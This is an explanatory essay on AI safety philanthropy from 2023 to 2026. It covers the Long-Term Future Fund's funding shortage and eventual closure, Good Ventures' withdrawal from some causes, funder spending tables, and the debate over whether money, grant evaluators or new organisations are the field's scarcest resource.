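Others questioned how urgent the need was. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Wentworth's post noted that the LTFF seemed to have $2 million in the bank, and said a list of 20 unfunded grants worth $10 million would be more convincing. In the comments on *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the funds as $140 three months later. Tyler Maule, a donor, found that implausible. He argued that if it were true, the LTFF could pay researchers half their grants immediately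 and the rest when larger donations came in. Linch replied that researchers with only three months' money would spend much of that time looking for jobs.

The appeal listed reasons not to give. Small grants might encourage talented people to live from one application to the next instead of working in technology, policy or academia. The fund also had less control over its grantees than an employer would, so it was less able to stop a project that turned out to be harmful. Parikh and Linch did not expect to solve either problem.

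### Whether more money would have helped

Wentworth himself thought that some kinds of money would do harm. He explained in the comments that he preferred no funding to government funding because of what he called the "median researcher" problem. In his view, work spreads through a field when its typical members find it convincing, whatever the best ones think. In psychology, he said, the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise a bad study, but the typical researcher did not, so studies that later failed to replicate became famous.

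Wentworth applied this to an imaginary government programme worth $100 billion a year. He expected that useless projects would quite soon make up more than 90% of alignment research. Newcomers would then learn the field from the people running those projects. Good researchers might keep working, but they would have trouble finding one another, and outsiders who asked an expert for advice would usually get bad advice.

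His main opponent thought the argument was about large sums and hard problems, whoever was paying. Alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so the opponent thought the field was unlikely to be too big already. The simplest assumption was that more secure jobs would lead more people to work on the problem, as they seemed to have done in French mathematics. Many alignment researchers had also done a significant part of their work in universities or with public support.

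Another commenter offered machine learning as a counterexample. The field is huge and gets much of its money from governments, yet it still makes progress, perhaps because experiments quickly show what works and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. Interpretability and other experimental alignment work might cope with an influx of money for the same reason. Wentworth replied that feedback is good on the problems people can see coming, which least need research, so a field that followed the good feedback would neglect the most dangerous problems.

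Later in the thread, Wentworth was confident that a large, badly targeted sum would do at least ten times less good than its size suggested. He was much less certain that it would do net harm, unless he counted faster progress in AI capabilities, which he expected public money to cause. The median-researcher argument therefore supports the view that government money would be largely wasted. To argue that it would be worse than nothing, Wentworth relied heavily on the claim about capabilities, for which he gave no evidence in the thread.

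His opponent also asked why private funders should be any better at recognising good alignment research. Wentworth answered that they had understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable. That was a reasonable defence of the early donors, but it applies less to those who arrive once alignment is mainstream, the people his post was inviting to give. His position is closer to the evaluator theory than the post's title suggests, since he thought money was useful only if someone competent decided where it went.

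### What evidence would settle these disagreements

Open Philanthropy's hiring will test whether staff or budget limited its spending in 2023. Staff were the limit if a larger technical safety team spends more while keeping the same bar for grants, and the budget was the limit if spending stays flat and the bar rises. Open Philanthropy could also publish how many proposals its staff had no time to investigate and how many they investigated and liked but turned down to save money.

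Lack of money probably limited the LTFF only up to a certain amount. The grants its managers had approved but were still holding needed only money. Habryka supported a modest sum beyond that rather than a huge one, partly because the fund had too few staff to use more. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered it "very" short of money for the next six months. He had said in the question session that grantmakers' time might become the limit again after the fundraising. If replies stayed slow after the money arrived, that would support his view.

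An independent fund is worth its extra cost if it finds good projects that Open Philanthropy would have missed or refused. Bergal's 10% overlap suggests that the LTFF was reaching different people, but it doesn't measure the quality of their work. EA Funds was working with outside investigators to compare its past grants with Open Philanthropy's. That comparison is the right kind of evidence, although useful research can take years to recognise.

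The dispute over public money is harder to settle because the two sides may not agree on what counts as good research. To check this, alignment researchers from rival schools could rank finished projects without knowing who had paid for them. If their rankings largely matched, a government could hire them as judges. Otherwise, Wentworth would be right that the field lacks a clear test of progress, but private grantmakers would have the same problem.

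## How funding developed from late 2023 to 2026

Wentworth left open whether the shortage of mid-2023 would pass or was "the new normal". At the LTFF, the worst of it lasted a few months. On 13 September 2023, Linch calculated that the $3.3 million raised, including Open Philanthropy's match, would let the fund spend about $550,000 a month for six months, short of its $1 million monthly target. By 21 December donors had used up the whole match, according to an update to the announcement by calebp (Parikh). The $1.75 million this required from donors, plus $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, was enough for about $875,000 a month for six months.

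The fund's bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the following spring, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024*. The fund could then support the kind of project it had stopped funding in July 2023, but not the kind it had stopped funding after FTX failed. Over the 11 months, it accepted 19% of applications, about half the rate that Bergal and colleagues had reported for the previous 16 months. Applications averaged 75 a month, down from 90 in early 2023, so a rise in applications doesn't explain the lower acceptance rate. Payments fell from about $760,000 a month to $490,000, roughly half of what the fund had wanted to spend.

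Meanwhile, other funders and employers had taken up some of the work the LTFF used to support. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund had become stricter about interpretability partly because its own grantees had helped popularize it. One grantee, Logan Smith, had received $40,000 every six months for two years and worked on a way to find readable features inside language models. Anthropic published similar research around the same time, and a senior figure in the field told the fund that Anthropic's version was much more valuable.

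In November 2024 the LTFF published another fictionalised list of applications close to its funding bar. One applicant with a full-time job wanted $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. Another wanted $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave. These applicants look more accomplished than the career changers of 2023, but the list doesn't distinguish narrow acceptances from narrow rejections, so it is poor evidence of how far the bar had moved.

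### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, but planned to keep increasing its giving overall. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision was its own and not Open Philanthropy's. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

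Moskovitz explained this in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, the forum copy of the announcement. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He felt responsible for whatever he funded, and no longer wanted that responsibility for the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (even if funding it seemed likely to do good on balance). A lack of money or evaluators therefore doesn't account for the decision.

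Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong, called the new policy a blacklist of a whole community. He had also stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, in large part because Open Philanthropy would no longer fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Lightspeed had been meant to bring in donors besides Tallinn and so reduce the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy.

Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems could be sentient, the rationality community, and outreach to high schools. He added groups that Good Ventures didn't fund for other reasons, such as think tanks abroad that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He guessed that only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money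 was available to organisations in these categories.

Todd had helped recommend grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, and estimated that these organisations faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher there. The round gave out more than $19 million, above the planned $5–15 million, but he still saw funding gaps. For example, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

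People disagreed about how far the withdrawal went. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided any policy work even slightly right of centre. He said it had ruled out only some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and that the boundaries were fuzzy. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

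Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, and mentioned the Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The fund had announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the money seems never to have arrived. Several other funders entered the field or expanded.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

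Manifund's figures, last updated on 1 November 2026, are partly estimates, and most of those for 2026 are plans or projections.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring materials since removed |
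| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plans, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
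| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | $11M | Projected from grants to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projected from grants to 1 November |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate from the LTFF's remaining money |

These figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's database listed only $287 million in grants for 2026, but it left out several large ones, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Adding the missing grants that Manifund names brings the total to about $530 million, a little over half the forecast for Coefficient. If all these funders together gave only half of what they expected to in 2026, the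 total would still be around 60% higher than in 2025.

Coefficient's share of total funding fell from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but this overstates how much less the field depends on one donor. Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient, joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. Tallinn's share of the recommended grants was $34.1 million, close to what the fund gave in all of 2025, and Moskovitz supplied the other $29 million, so nearly all of the fund's growth came from him.

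Coefficient's growth suggests that its spending had been limited by staff rather than money, a question debated in 2023. Its technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled, and the team thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same, though it was judging its own grants. The organisation had already admitted that it expanded technical spending too slowly in 2024, partly because it had trouble hiring senior people. The supply of good proposals was probably growing too, but it would be odd for it to have more than tripled in the same year that the staff tripled.

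### The end of the LTFF

The LTFF, one of the two funders Wentworth had originally cited as evidence of a money shortage, shrank while the rest of the field grew. Through 2024 it had given $5–6 million a year, in 100–200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. In August 2026 Parikh announced that it was closing, with about $3.7 million still unspent. That was more than three times what it gave in 2025, so a lack of donations can hardly explain the fund's decline in its last two years.

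Parikh gave several reasons for closing the LTFF. When the fund began in 2017, few others supported AI safety, but by 2026 other funders were running large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The fund's managers also had other work that they thought would do more good. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations, because Parikh thought they developed better judgement than full-time grantmakers. But handling many small grants benefits from dedicated staff, and he didn't want to give up his other work.

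The fund also faced legal difficulties. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the LTFF, could easily support most of what the fund wanted to do. But many of the grants Parikh was most excited about were harder to support, because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or came close to political advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he ended up choosing what to consider based on what the Centre could handle. He thought this policy was reasonable for the Centre, but he did not want to work under it.

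About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund took a new name because Parikh didn't want the new team to inherit a reputation based on other people's decisions. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, which addresses one of Bergal's main criticisms of the old structure. It plans to make early-stage grants, typically below $150,000. By 1 November it had not published any grants, and it warned applicants on its application form of longer waits than usual.

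BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, compared with just over 820 in the LTFF's entire history. Most were "rapid grants", which averaged about $3,000 and took an average of five days to decide. Another 95 went to people changing careers and averaged about $59,000. Coefficient had given BlueDot $25.6 million before handing its own career-transition programme over to it in September 2026, so it is clearer that BlueDot adds grant evaluators to the field than that it adds independent money.

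Manifund had funded about 167 projects in 2026 with $7 million. In July, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the method behind Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank projects, funders choose which evaluators to trust and how much, and funders who want the same project split the cost. The first round, like Lightspeed's, grew beyond its planned budget. Lightcone had expected to distribute $15–25 million, but by November it expected to distribute about $45 million.

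Some small projects still missed out. In July, grantmaking.ai, a new programme under Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 of its 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 58 would have cost roughly $1.8 million more. Some may have found money elsewhere, but the round was funding-limited in the sense Wentworth meant.

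### The dispute over what is scarce

In spring 2026, while recruiting for Coefficient, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. He argued that most of that money was held up because only a tiny number of people could find and check opportunities. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Julian Hazell, who had just left Muehlhauser's team, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were doing this work full-time. At Coefficient, he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

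The writer Scott Alexander didn't see how this could be true. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people like him for a month or two and moved millions of dollars to such groups. He argued that if this was easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it was hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm and should stop.

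Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation Coefficient liked might still lack money. It might be looking for other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient, and money from elsewhere was scarcer. It might have good uses for more money that fell below Coefficient's bar. It might have become able to use more money since its last grant, and Coefficient couldn't recheck this every few months. Or it might be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Alexander's information could also be out of date, and he might have missed a large grant that Coefficient had just approved.

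The reply contains substantial concessions. Organisations waiting for a recheck or stuck in the queue are evidence for Muehlhauser's case for hiring. But more staff at Coefficient would not fix the shortage of money at organisations looking for independent donors, and organisations with projects below the bar would benefit from any donor with a lower one.

Muehlhauser's stronger answer was that the new staff would spend much of their time working out what the field was missing, designing organisations to provide it, and persuading people to start them, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly did. This work takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient had closed one of its calls for proposals to free up time for it.

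Muehlhauser's view is thus close to that of the Transformative AI Fund, which argued in its launch announcement that organisations are the scarce resource. Money has to go to groups that can hire people and run projects, and the field has many programmes for training individuals but few for starting organisations. The fund hoped that early money would persuade more people to start one, since a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

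When Parikh closed the LTFF, he doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to spending billions well. He wanted the field to get better at noticing important considerations that others had missed, and at acting on them. His view is the hardest of the three to test because, if he is right, the field will spend its money on the wrong things, and this may not be obvious for years. Coefficient's figures support Muehlhauser's view for 2025. They don't show whether three times as many evaluators could spend three times as much again, which the evaluators could not do if organisations are the limit.

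All three views assume that much more money is coming. Much of it would come from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Those promises were worth about $38 billion at the company's early-2026 valuation, but they aren't legally binding. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said the prospect reminded them of the people who left their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund was giving, before its money disappeared.

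Political groups still reported a shortage of funding in 2026. American charities can do only limited lobbying, and a private foundation such as Good Ventures faces tighter restrictions and can't support election campaigns. In a forum post about the expected Anthropic money, one commenter described charitable research as "flush with money" and lobbying groups as still highly funding-constrained, and urged individual donors to switch from research to lobbying. Another commenter thought funders were badly neglecting campaigns to pause AI development. Both were advocates for the work they wanted funded, but the legal limits apply however much money a foundation has.

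### Wentworth's four lessons

Wentworth's advice that wealthy people should stop holding back was good in 2023 and still good when Todd wrote in early 2025. By 2026, whether it was good advice depended more on what they would fund. Coefficient estimated that the opportunities it recommended to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar from Good Ventures. A new donor who only added to Coefficient's usual grants would miss most of that advantage.

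The case for earning to give depended on the funding shortage lasting. For someone who started in mid-2023 and wanted to support small projects or the areas Good Ventures avoided, it lasted at least a year and a half. The case looks weaker for anyone who could have become a grantmaker. A donor giving $50,000 a year would need 600 years to match the $30 million that Muehlhauser expected a new hire to direct in one year, although much of that money would eventually be spent anyway, and few applicants get the job. The remaining argument for earning to give, raised in the discussion in lukeprog's quick takes, is that someone who learns that Good Ventures won't fund a cause they care about may do better to earn money for it than to work on it.

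Wentworth also expected grants for training and recruitment to lose their appeal. This happened at the LTFF, where the typical early-career applicant scored below the funding bar into 2024. Elsewhere the prediction failed within about two years. By then MATS, the mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS, had grown from a first cohort of five fellows to cohorts of around 100 several times a year, and BlueDot was offering career changers up to $200,000.

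His suggestion that applicants ask for less had some support in 2023. In a comment on calebp's announcement, a volunteer organiser suggested that the funds ask promising applicants for a version of their project at a third of the cost. Parikh replied that the funds were comfortable adjusting budgets but worried about making offers that people wanted to refuse but didn't dare to. The organiser answered that 30% of a requested budget would be much better than a rejection. By 2026 the largest funder was giving the opposite advice. Hazell described pushing applicants to be more ambitious as a normal part of a grantmaker's job.
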